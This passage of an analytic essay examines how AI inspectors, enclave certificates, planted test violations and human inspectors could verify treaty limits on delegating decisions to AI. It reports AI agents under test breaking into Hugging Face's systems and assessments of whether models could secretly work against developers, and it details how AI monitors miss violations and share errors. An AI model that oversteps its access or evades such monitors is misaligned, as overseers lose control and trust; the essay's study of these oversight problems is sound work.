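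The expected answer was yes for two of the five questions, which were whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from that code. The system answered yes 37 times out of 42. The other five answers were "no" or "partial", and they seemed correct when Rowstron inspected them. For instance, one set of code lacked the modified operating-system files that its paper relied on. He then gave the questioning program the wrong paper for each set of code, and all 42 answers were no.

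The other three questions were about the code alone: whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The wrong paper should not have affected these answers, yet 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron thinks these were borderline cases, and he is probably right, but this result should worry a treaty commission most. Whether code counts as "production quality" is a matter of judgment, much like whether a manager really made a decision, and the same system gave different answers to such questions about the same files.

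As a further check, Rowstron gave another AI tool full access to the code and asked it the same questions. Its answers were the same as the prototype's on every question about whether code and paper matched, but differed on 11 of the other 63 results. In one case the prototype had rated the code complete, while the other tool found that the source files were empty shells.

The questioning program also writes a report, although it receives only the one-word answers and none of the files. One of its reports named the wrong main programming language. A commission could easily mistake such a report for the auditor's reasons, when it is another program's guess at them.

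The trial did not test the hardest conditions. Rowstron emulated the enclave on an ordinary processor. The auditor sent what it read to an outside model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the owner of the files would have had to trust Google. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand. The other AI tool apparently ran on the same Gemini model, so the two could make the same mistakes. The researchers whose code he audited had published it openly and had nothing to hide.

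### What the signature shows

At the end of an audit, Arden holds a signed certificate. If the hardware is sound, the certificate shows that the agreed auditing program ran in an enclave, that it worked from files with particular fingerprints, and that it gave a particular answer to a particular question.

Similar certificates already work on real enclave hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system on Amazon's enclaves that ties an AI model's test score to the exact model, test code and test data. Running a small Llama model this way cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. The researchers think newer hardware could bring the extra cost down to about a factor of five.

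Schnabl and colleagues point out that everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker. Arden and Belmark could run each audit on hardware from several makers, so that each government could rely on the certificate it trusted. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves would expose Belmark's files.

If the auditor sends its material to an outside model, as in Rowstron's trial, the certificate identifies the program that sent the material but not the model that did the reasoning.

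Even with everything inside the enclave, the certificate does not show that the files are complete or true. The company draws up the list of fingerprints, and the auditor never sees a file the company leaves out. A form that a manager filled in falsely still has a valid fingerprint. Rowstron accepts that a company might also write its files to mislead the auditor, and relies on the signed record to preserve proof of the attempt.

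The certificate also does not show that the answer follows from the files. If the auditor misread the records of model 212, Arden would receive the wrong answer with a valid signature. Similarly, a notary's stamp confirms who signed a document and when, but not whether the document is accurate.

### Ten million records

People could check whether the verdicts are right by opening some of the files. Suppose Belmark agrees to this, and the AI inspector has gone through 10 million records, 100 of which are violations. It finds 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful records, which would be an excellent performance.

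| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 |
| Lawful records | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

Of the 10,095 flagged records, only 95, fewer than 1%, are real violations. Reviewing all the flagged records at ten minutes each would take people about 1,680 hours, roughly one inspector's working year. The two governments could staff that review, but Belmark would have to show foreigners about 10,000 lawful records so that they could confirm the 95 violations.

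The five missed violations are much harder to deal with, because they lie among nearly 10 million records that nobody has flagged. Suppose people read a randomly chosen share f of those records. The chance that all five violations fall outside that share is about (1 − f)⁵. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one of them, they need

1 − (1 − f)⁵ = 0.95, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

They would have to read 45% of the unflagged records, or about 4.5 million. That would take 750,000 hours, a year's work for about 450 people, even if they recognised every violation they read. If they overlooked 30% of violations, as radiologists did with rare cancers, they would have to read 64% of the unflagged records.

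Even detecting a bad inspector by reading records at random would take a lot of work. If the AI inspector found only half of the violations, the other 50 would remain among the unflagged records. People would have to read about 580,000 of these records, which would take 97,000 hours, to have a 95% chance of finding one violation.

### Planted violations

Planting violations removes the need to search, because the people who plant them know where they are. Suppose Arden and Belmark place 300 fabricated breaches among the 10 million records, and the AI inspector reports all 300. If it missed a share m of such breaches, its chance of a perfect score would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

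(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

An AI inspector that missed more than about 1% of such breaches would find all 300 planted ones less than one time in twenty. If an inspector did find them all, the two governments could therefore say with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 1% of such breaches. The AI inspector in the example, which misses 5% of violations, would probably miss about 15 of the planted ones, and its chance of finding all 300 would be about one in five million.

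The strength of this test depends on how many breaches the governments plant, not on the number of records or the rarity of real violations. A perfect score on 30 planted breaches would limit the miss rate only to 9.5%, while a perfect score on 1,000 would limit it to 0.3%. If each breach took one person eight hours to fabricate, 300 would take 2,400 hours, compared with 750,000 hours for random reading. Nobody would have to open a genuine file, because the enclave could report just how many planted breaches the AI inspector had flagged and how many records it had flagged in total. The total matters because a system that flagged every record would also find all 300.

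The 1% figure applies only to violations that resemble the planted ones. Suppose 80% of real violations are of kinds the governments thought to plant, and the AI inspector misses 1% of those but half of the rest. Its true miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%, while the test still shows 1%.

It may be hard to find anyone who can write realistic breaches. Arden doesn't know what Belmark's records look like, because it isn't allowed to read them. Belmark knows, but has no reason to make the test difficult. Arden could write outlines of breaches in secret, and a program in the enclave could fill in names, dates and formats from Belmark's files. Rowstron's prototype would need changes to allow this, since the company supplies and fingerprints every file. The enclave would also have to keep track of the planted records, so that nobody accused a ministry of a breach that was only part of the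 test.

People who construct test cases also make mistakes. Dong (2026) reports in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* that one AI auditor flagged 12 of 74 items that were supposed to be free of faults. On later review, eight of the 12 flags proved to be correct, because those items contained real defects accidentally introduced during construction. Without that review, the auditor would have seemed less accurate than it was.

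A test result also applies only to the exact system tested, including its instructions. In one of Dong's experiments, an AI auditor read 56 faulty programs and flagged 10. With one added sentence telling it to look for whatever the visible tests did not cover, it flagged 25. Arden and Belmark would need to agree on both the model and the wording of its instructions, and repeat the test whenever either changed.

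Both governments must agree that a planted violation is a violation. They could not use the case of the manager who followed a model for six weeks and signed in twenty seconds until they agreed on whether she had made the decision. AI auditors may miss the most violations in unsettled cases like this. Dong gave auditors 110 faulty programs, and no model from the three families tested flagged 57 of them in any reading. Two AI raters later judged that in 44 of the 57, the written specification left unclear what the program should have done.

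This requirement has an advantage, though, because to write 300 test cases with agreed answers, diplomats would have to decide what the rule means in each one. They would do some of the interpretation that they might otherwise leave to whoever labelled the training data.

### Paying someone to notice

Economic theory also uses planted violations as a way to pay someone whose only job is to notice things. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) works out when a contract can get a monitor to do his job even though watching takes effort and nobody else sees what he observes. Rahman (2010), an earlier working paper of the same title, explains the idea with the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with each night's bills.

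If Ann pays Bob for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count the money. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob cannot tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

Rahman calculates the payments for a similar pair, a worker and his monitor. Applied to Ann and Bob, let μ be the share of nights on which Ann leaves the till alone, and let an evening's rest be worth 1 to Bob. Ann pays him 1/μ for correctly reporting no mismatch and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting one. If Bob counts every night, he earns on average

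μ × 1/μ + (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) = 2

If he rests and always reports no mismatch, he gets the rest, worth 1, and earns μ × 1/μ = 1 on average, which also totals 2. He gets the same total if he rests and always reports a mismatch. He therefore gains nothing by guessing, and if Ann pays slightly more, he does better by counting. If she takes money on one night in a hundred, she must pay him about 1 on an ordinary night and 100 when he catches her.

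An AI inspector doesn't need to be paid to read files, so planted violations would measure its performance without motivating it. They could still motivate the people who build it and review its verdicts. The firm that built it might be paid only if the system found the planted breaches. The commission's reviewers, like the people in the experiments, may approve whatever a system recommends. They might be tested with planted wrong verdicts in cases where they could see the evidence.

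Rahman's contract can fail if the worker tells the monitor when the owner is testing them, because both can then stop making an effort. A treaty would have the same weakness, so whoever plants breaches would have to keep the list of them secret from the AI inspector's developers and from the ministries under inspection.

Adding officials to watch the people who keep the list may not prevent corruption. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, analyses guardians who care only about their own rewards and monitor one another in a chain. If neighbours in the chain can make corrupt deals to drop a punishment, no such chain works unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Arden and Belmark have some protection against this because each wants to catch the other, so a team with members from both countries would find it harder to make such deals than colleagues in a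 single agency would.

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners in this way, and Rahman gives these tests as an example of his contract in use. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation regulator's plan to insert fictional images of guns and other items into X-ray scans at random and record how screeners responded. Many airports use such a system because real threats are so rare, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

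Airports have also had to learn how to interpret the results. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data until the sample is large enough, using a large library of images that represent the items screeners are supposed to find, and allowing for how difficult each image is, which depends on factors such as the object's angle and the clutter in the bag. A compliance test would need the same care, since we would learn little about an AI inspector by testing it on 300 copies of one obvious breach.

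### A second inspector

A second AI inspector could read the same files, again without any person opening them. How much it would help depends on whether the two miss the same violations. Let m be the share of violations that each of them misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If two AI inspectors each miss 5% of violations and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both miss only 0.25%. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the errors of ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. At that correlation, both inspectors would miss about 1.25% of violations, which is five times as many as if their errors were independent but a quarter of what one misses alone.

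A second AI inspector would therefore be worth having, but it would give human reviewers more work. If they had to review every record that either inspector flagged, and the same correlation held for false alarms, they would have to read about 18,000 records, which would take 3,000 hours.

Each additional inspector adds less information than the last. When the average correlation is ρ, n judges provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For ten judges with ρ = 0.21, this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. They found even stronger correlation among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

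The problem also appears in law, which is closer to compliance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If several AI inspectors agree about what a rule means, they may share a misreading.

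Better models may not solve this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models. Raw agreement would have misled them, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. The researchers therefore measured agreement beyond chance:

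κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If those two models were in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also depends on which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap in errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

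Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Similarly, an AI inspector enforcing a delegation limit might find a manager's reasons for a release too convincing if a model similar to its own had drafted them. The study used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so it gives only an indication of how today's systems would judge real files.

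Buying the second inspector from another company does not guarantee independence. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small software services that an AI system had to build and test. A separate copy of the same model, working without the builder's notes, detected 95.4% of the faults on average. Another company's model detected 85.1% and did no better on any fault. The researchers tried only one such pair, so the other company's model may have been weaker at the task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

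Arden and Belmark could test how independent their two inspectors were by giving both the same 300 planted breaches and counting how many both missed.

### Evidence that a program can check

An agreement could also require the AI inspector to point to its evidence. In the audit system that Dong studied, the model cites the file and passage behind each number in a report, and an ordinary program checks that the passage is there and contains the number.

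Dong tested this on 74 faulty scientific reports. In 49 of them, the report, the results file and the computation log did not all agree, and the checking program flagged all 49. It flagged none of the other 25, where the same wrong number appeared in all three places. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code, although two of its 23 objections relied on wrong calculations.

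Arden and Belmark could divide the work in the same way. To report that managers signed 388 forms in less than a minute each, the AI inspector would have to cite each form and the log entry for each recommendation. A short program in the enclave would confirm that the entries existed, that their fingerprints matched and that every interval between recommendation and signature was under a minute. Both governments could read this program in advance, which they cannot usefully do with a model's weights. The enclave would then release only a statement that all the citations were correct. The commission would know that the AI inspector had not invented its evidence, without having seen the files.

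In Sion and April's study, an automatic check that acted only on the verdict from their best verifier's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Six of those blocks happened because the researchers' own testing software recorded tests it could not run as failures. This fault was discovered because the AI system that had built the programs saw the failed tests and disputed them. Sion and April conclude that people need to see the evidence and any objections to it, since a bare "block" message gives them nothing to resolve.

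It is easier to require citations for an accusation than for a clearance, because an AI inspector that alleges a breach can cite the record that shows it, while a verdict of "complied" usually means that the inspector found nothing wrong. For every release the inspector clears, the two governments could require it to cite a record of a person considering the release before the AI system made its recommendation. The checking program could then list the releases that had no such record. The program could not determine whether what the person wrote amounted to a decision, so someone would still have to settle what the record must contain.

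## Could people do the inspecting instead?

People could inspect AI companies if governments let a rival's officials see almost everything. Human inspectors would find it much harder to cover millions of ministry decisions, and even the main recent proposal for human inspection allows for AI to do the searching.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Supporters of human inspection argue that it needs political will but no new technology. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026, makes this case for whole-lab inspection, in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. It disputes the view that an American–Chinese slowdown must wait years for monitoring devices that protect secrets and can withstand attack by a state.

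The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records, so they could investigate but not operate anything. According to the commentary, much of this material already exists because most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. Inspectors would also work alongside the staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand. The commentary compares hiding a forbidden training run from the inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without an air traffic controller noticing.

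Some of the rules inspectors would enforce are delegation limits. They could prevent AI systems from starting training runs or authorising new deployments, and could limit how long AI agents work on their own. These limits are close to the Arden–Belmark rule that a person must decide on each release, which someone on site would be well placed to check. An inspector who sat in on the Belmark company's weekly meetings would have watched the manager follow her model for six weeks, and would not have had to guess from a timestamp whether she had thought about her decisions.

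The paper does allow for one use of AI. Inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside systems, to search the data for possible violations, which people would then review. People would still decide what a suspicious record showed, what the rule meant and what to do. But AI would largely decide where to look, and it would in effect clear every record it did not flag. If inspectors used the company's own agents, the company would also be supplying the system that searched its records.

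Human investigators have already had to rely on AI to do their work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, went into OpenAI to investigate. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Their investigation covered a single incident, whereas a treaty inspector would have to cover everything a company did in a year.

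### How much people would have to read

Suppose people tried to read Belmark's 10 million records without AI, at one minute each:

10,000,000 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 167,000 hours

That is 83 person-years of 2,000 hours each, or about 100 allowing for holidays and training. Two large states could afford a hundred inspectors. But a minute per record is only long enough to notice that something looks odd. At an hour per record, the two states would need about 6,000 inspectors. The work would also grow with the company's use of AI, because twice as many agents produce roughly twice as many logs.

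Inspectors can read far less if they look for habits instead of single breaches. An office that lets AI decide will usually do it again and again, since the purpose is to save time. Suppose the 10 million records come from 1,000 offices with 10,000 records each, and inspectors read 30 records from every office at ten minutes each. That takes 5,000 hours, or a year's work for three inspectors. If AI unlawfully made half of an office's decisions, the sample would almost certainly include one of them. If AI made one in twenty, the chance would be

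1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

If there was only one unlawful detention in an office's records, the inspectors would have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

An inspector who doubts the file can ask the manager what worried her about model 212 and why she released it anyway. If she has no idea, her signature means little, however long she took over it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nuclear inspectors already interview staff, and considers a similar right for AI agreements. It expects such interviews to be useful when little is at stake. But a state with something serious to hide could keep inspectors away from anyone who had witnessed a violation, or give the work only to people it trusted. Showing that no secret team exists is also much harder than showing what a known team does.

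Whistleblowers save reading because they can tell inspectors where to look. Suppose n people know about a violation and each has a chance q of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, this comes to 64% when 50 people know and 10% when only five do. Whistleblowing therefore works worst against violations of a delegation limit. A ministry that replaces 50 officials with an AI system and five technicians breaks the rule and removes most of the people who could have reported it.

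Fear lowers q as well. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. A Belmark official who confided in an inspector from Arden would risk more than her job, because her government might treat it as spying.

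### What the inspectors would learn

An inspector who only walked through a data centre would learn little beyond its layout and equipment, according to the Oxford report. A whole-lab inspector who read a company's code and messages for months would learn far more, including how it trained its models, which experiments had failed and what it planned to build next.

The AI Frontiers commentary accepts this but argues that such secrets leak anyway. Researchers change employers, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on the company's internal chat. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, and hackers can get in through software flaws or the hardware supply chain. On this view, a company that can't keep its secrets from a rival state gives up little by admitting that state's inspectors.

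The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative agrees that an inspection doesn't weaken a state's security if spies would have revealed the same information. But it doubts that intelligence is that reliable, or that both sides would learn as much as each other from it. AI companies also behave as if they still have secrets to protect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes their concern that the outside evaluators they had invited might take proprietary information to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

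The leak argument is weaker still for an interior ministry. According to the Oxford report, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he worried they would expose his security apparatus to foreign attack. Belmark's government might feel the same about letting inspectors see files on whom it detains and why.

Some sites might admit no inspectors. In a LessWrong discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a reader objected that inspectors would never see a classified site and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. A defender of the proposal replied that large numbers of chips are hard to hide, so other states could punish or sabotage a site that refused inspectors, as they have done with uranium enrichment plants. That threat might deter secret training of large models, but it would do much less to enforce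 a delegation limit, because an AI system that recommends whom to detain could run on a few chips.

### Isolated auditors

Another way to protect secrets is to isolate the people who see them. Microsoft and Huawei already do a mild version of this by letting governments read source code on tightly controlled premises. The Oxford report extends the idea to treaties. The two governments would set up a data centre in a neutral location, monitor it together and perhaps cut it off from outside networks. Human assessors inside would examine only the material that the inspected state had agreed to show them. For each judgment, they would send both governments only a yes or a no. The report also mentions flags that people could watch from far outside the building.

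Afterwards the assessors might have to avoid jobs with governments and major AI companies for some years. In the most extreme version, they would live and work in isolation for years. They could inspect the most sensitive material first, then do useful work on less sensitive cases for the rest of their confinement. Baker and colleagues thought auditors might volunteer for such conditions. The Oxford authors consider the extreme version unworkable in most situations, but would keep it available for a dispute that no automated test could settle and that might otherwise end an important agreement.

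Isolated assessors would be most useful for such appeals, since few people would take the job and those few could not read millions of records. The commission still could not form its own view of a case, just as it could not if an AI inspector gave it a one-word answer. But a person would have made the judgment and could explain it if the governments later allowed her to speak.

### When more monitoring only makes more work

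If people judge compliance and AI searches for violations, better searching can create more cases without producing more compliance. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) analyses a regulator that invests in detection and a firm that chooses whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and punishes the violation, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the violation into a new form that the regulator must detect again. Because the punishment is limited, the firm may comply from the start, offend until the regulator recognises the violation, or keep redesigning it indefinitely.

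A much simpler model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a Belmark company gains 10 a month by letting AI decide, pays a penalty of 5 each time inspectors catch it, and must spend 15 to redesign its paperwork so that the practice looks different. If inspectors take T months to recognise each version, a redesign earns the company

10T − 5 − 15

This is positive if T is more than two months. The first violation needs no redesign, so it earns 10T − 5, which is positive if T is more than half a month.

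| Time to recognise each version | What the company does | Cases for inspectors | Time in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Redesigns every time | 1 a year | All year |
| 3 months | Redesigns every time | 4 a year | All year |
| 1 month | Stops when caught | 1 in total | 1 month |
| 10 days | Complies from the start | None | None |

Cutting the time from twelve months to three quadruples the inspectors' work without preventing any days of violation. If the company uses its own AI to lower the cost of a redesign from 15 to 1, the threshold for redesigning falls from two months to 0.6 months. Inspectors who need a month would then catch the same practice twelve times a year.

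Jin and colleagues likewise find that more monitoring may only add work until investment passes a threshold, and that the threshold is higher if the firm also has AI. They add that when people with limited time must review what the AI flags, its false alarm rate matters as much as how intensively it monitors. If an AI search flags 10,000 records and the reviewers can read only 5,000, they will on average miss half of the real violations it found.

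*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a legal article on the same problem, distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it. It argues that enforcement depends on how quickly an agency learns new patterns. At Belmark, someone has to recognise that a manager who now waits two minutes before signing, or who signs reasons that AI wrote for her, is still doing what she did before. An inspector who knows the company may see this sooner than a system trained on last year's violations.

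### What outside evaluators have been allowed to see

The closest thing to whole-lab inspection so far is the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said these outside researchers would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak with staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge.

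But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms, though. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In October, Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

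On 16 November OpenAI announced a first round of assessments with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can use some of the resources that its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the terms:

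| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only internally |
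| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Whole-lab inspectors would read all of a company's messages, but these assessors cannot read its internal chat. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

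Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation on such terms is not independent. thezvi welcomes the assessments but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. None of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the task that would be most like a compliance inspection. The assessors will write reports, and OpenAI will decide what to do about them.

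This is limited evidence about treaties, because a state that had agreed to inspections could not set the terms of each visit by itself. But these companies volunteered and chose the organisations the evaluators came from. Rival governments would have stronger reasons to limit inspectors' access.

### The failings of human inspectors

Inspectors who need the inspected party's goodwill have a reason to go easy on it. The METR and Redwood researchers originally had two days at OpenAI but ended up with six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They were candid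 about this influence, but other inspectors might not notice it in themselves.

Money can have the same effect. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes unequal power between AI companies and evaluators, and potential conflicts of interest. For instance, Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

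A company would find it harder to win over inspectors from a rival state, because their salaries and careers depend on their own government, but their loyalty to that government brings a different bias. Arden's inspectors might treat a doubtful signature as a breach while Belmark's inspectors excused it, and both teams might be sincere. Some of Arden's inspectors might also be spies. Inspectors from neutral countries would avoid the worst of these problems, which is probably why the test ban treaty keeps nationals of the accusing and accused states off its teams.

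Fatigue would affect inspectors from any country. At one minute per record, an inspector reads 480 records in an eight-hour day. If 100 of the 10 million records are violations, she will see one about every 208 working days. The radiologists who overlooked rare cancers saw cases far more often than that. An AI inspector doesn't tire, but it can apply one misreading of the rule to all 10 million records. A hundred people would probably make different mistakes and argue about them.

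### Three ways to divide the work

The table compares the options for 10 million records, using the earlier example of an AI inspector that flags about 10,000 of them.

| | People only | AI searches, people decide | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A sample, or every record with about 100 inspectors | AI reads every record, people read those it flags | AI reads every record |
| What a rival's officials learn | Whatever they read, and what they see on site | The contents of about 10,000 records, nearly all lawful | A few words per case |
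| Speed | A year to read everything | A quick search, then about 1,700 hours of review | As fast as the computers run |
| Who forms the judgment | People | People for accusations, AI for nearly all clearances | AI |

Whether the middle option is a good compromise depends on which mistakes a government fears. Belmark's government would get most of the protection that human inspection offers against false accusations, because a person would examine every accusation before the commission heard it. Arden's main fear is that Belmark will cheat undetected. The middle option is hardly better at preventing that than letting AI decide, because in both cases AI alone clears 99.9% of the records.

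Arden and Belmark could also have people inspect the company and an AI inspect the ministries. Spending a full working day on each of the company's 400 releases would take 3,200 hours, or about a year's work for two inspectors. They could attend meetings, interview managers and read the important files themselves, and they would learn the kind of secrets that the whole-lab authors expect to leak anyway. But the ministries make two million decisions a year, and their files are the ones a government would least want a foreigner to read. An AI inspector would therefore be hardest to replace in judging who decided to detain a suspect.

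## If the inspector is accurate, does it matter that people no longer judge?

It could still matter, for two reasons. People who stop judging compliance may lose control over what the rules come to mean, which could make outcomes worse years later even if each verdict is right. Some legal scholars also argue that people should judge one another whatever the outcomes.

Suppose that in trials the AI inspector gets 990 of 1,000 verdicts right, while human inspectors get 950 right. If Arden and Belmark kept human inspectors, they would get 40 more verdicts wrong in every 1,000, each a false accusation or a missed violation. Anyone who prefers human inspectors has to explain what benefit would justify those extra mistakes.

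### The argument from gradual disempowerment

One answer comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument concerns whole societies and has six steps:

1. Governments, economies and cultures currently serve people's wishes fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these institutions need human labour and thought.
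3. If AI takes over that work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Institutions affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads. For example, a company can use its economic power to shape the laws that govern it.
6. If enough institutions drift in this way, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues would call that an existential catastrophe.

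None of these steps depends on AI making mistakes or disobeying anyone. Each system could do exactly what its users asked while people as a whole lost influence.

The main historical support is for the third step. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxes and can act more independently of citizens. This is only an analogy, since even an oil state needs human soldiers and clerks. The paper does little to defend the first step, which people in many countries would dispute. But the argument can still hold with a weaker version of that step, that institutions serve people better than they would if they did not need people.

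Kulveit and colleagues also stress that people apply the law with discretion, and that police and soldiers can refuse orders. People who judge compliance have similar discretion. An inspector whose superiors tell her to ignore a file can refuse or tell a journalist. Diplomats can delay a case while they negotiate, as the IAEA's governors did over Iran, and a judge can notice that a rule makes no sense in a case its drafters didn't foresee.

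Governments may see an advantage in removing this discretion. As Kulveit and colleagues observe, AI systems that remain under control do not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Suppose that Arden and Belmark both find it convenient to let AI choose whom to detain. They would have to keep a hundred people quiet if the inspectors were human, but they could agree to change an AI inspector's instructions, and it would apply the new ones accurately.

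### What a small inspectorate has to lose

This argument is weaker for an inspectorate than for an economy. Governments need their citizens because millions of them work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Checking Belmark's two million decisions a year would take between 200 and 1,200 inspectors, by the earlier estimates. If AI replaced all of them, the government would lose little tax revenue, and a strike by 1,200 inspectors would not bring down a government. Including the diplomats and judges who handle treaty disputes would make little difference.

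Even if the inspector is accurate, people would lose the final say on the rules. An inspector can be accurate only about questions that already have an answer, and there is no settled answer to whether the manager who signed in twenty seconds made the decision. The trial in which the AI inspector scored 990 out of 1,000 could only compare its verdicts with answers that people had already settled. A new kind of case has no such answer, so the inspector's verdict decides how the rule applies.

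One such answer can shift a lot of authority. Suppose Belmark's officials spend between one and three minutes on each of 300,000 of their two million decisions. If the AI inspector counts one minute as enough time for a person to have decided, Belmark can in practice let AI settle those 300,000 cases and stay within the limit, but it can't if the inspector requires three minutes. Whoever chooses between those readings has more influence over the spread of AI in government than all the inspectors had through their work.

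The argument therefore still applies to inspection, but it supports a narrower demand than having people read every file. Diplomats could keep the last word by ruling on the ten or twenty unclear questions that came up each year, while AI did the rest, provided that the AI inspector recognised those questions and passed them on.

### One delegation to prevent many

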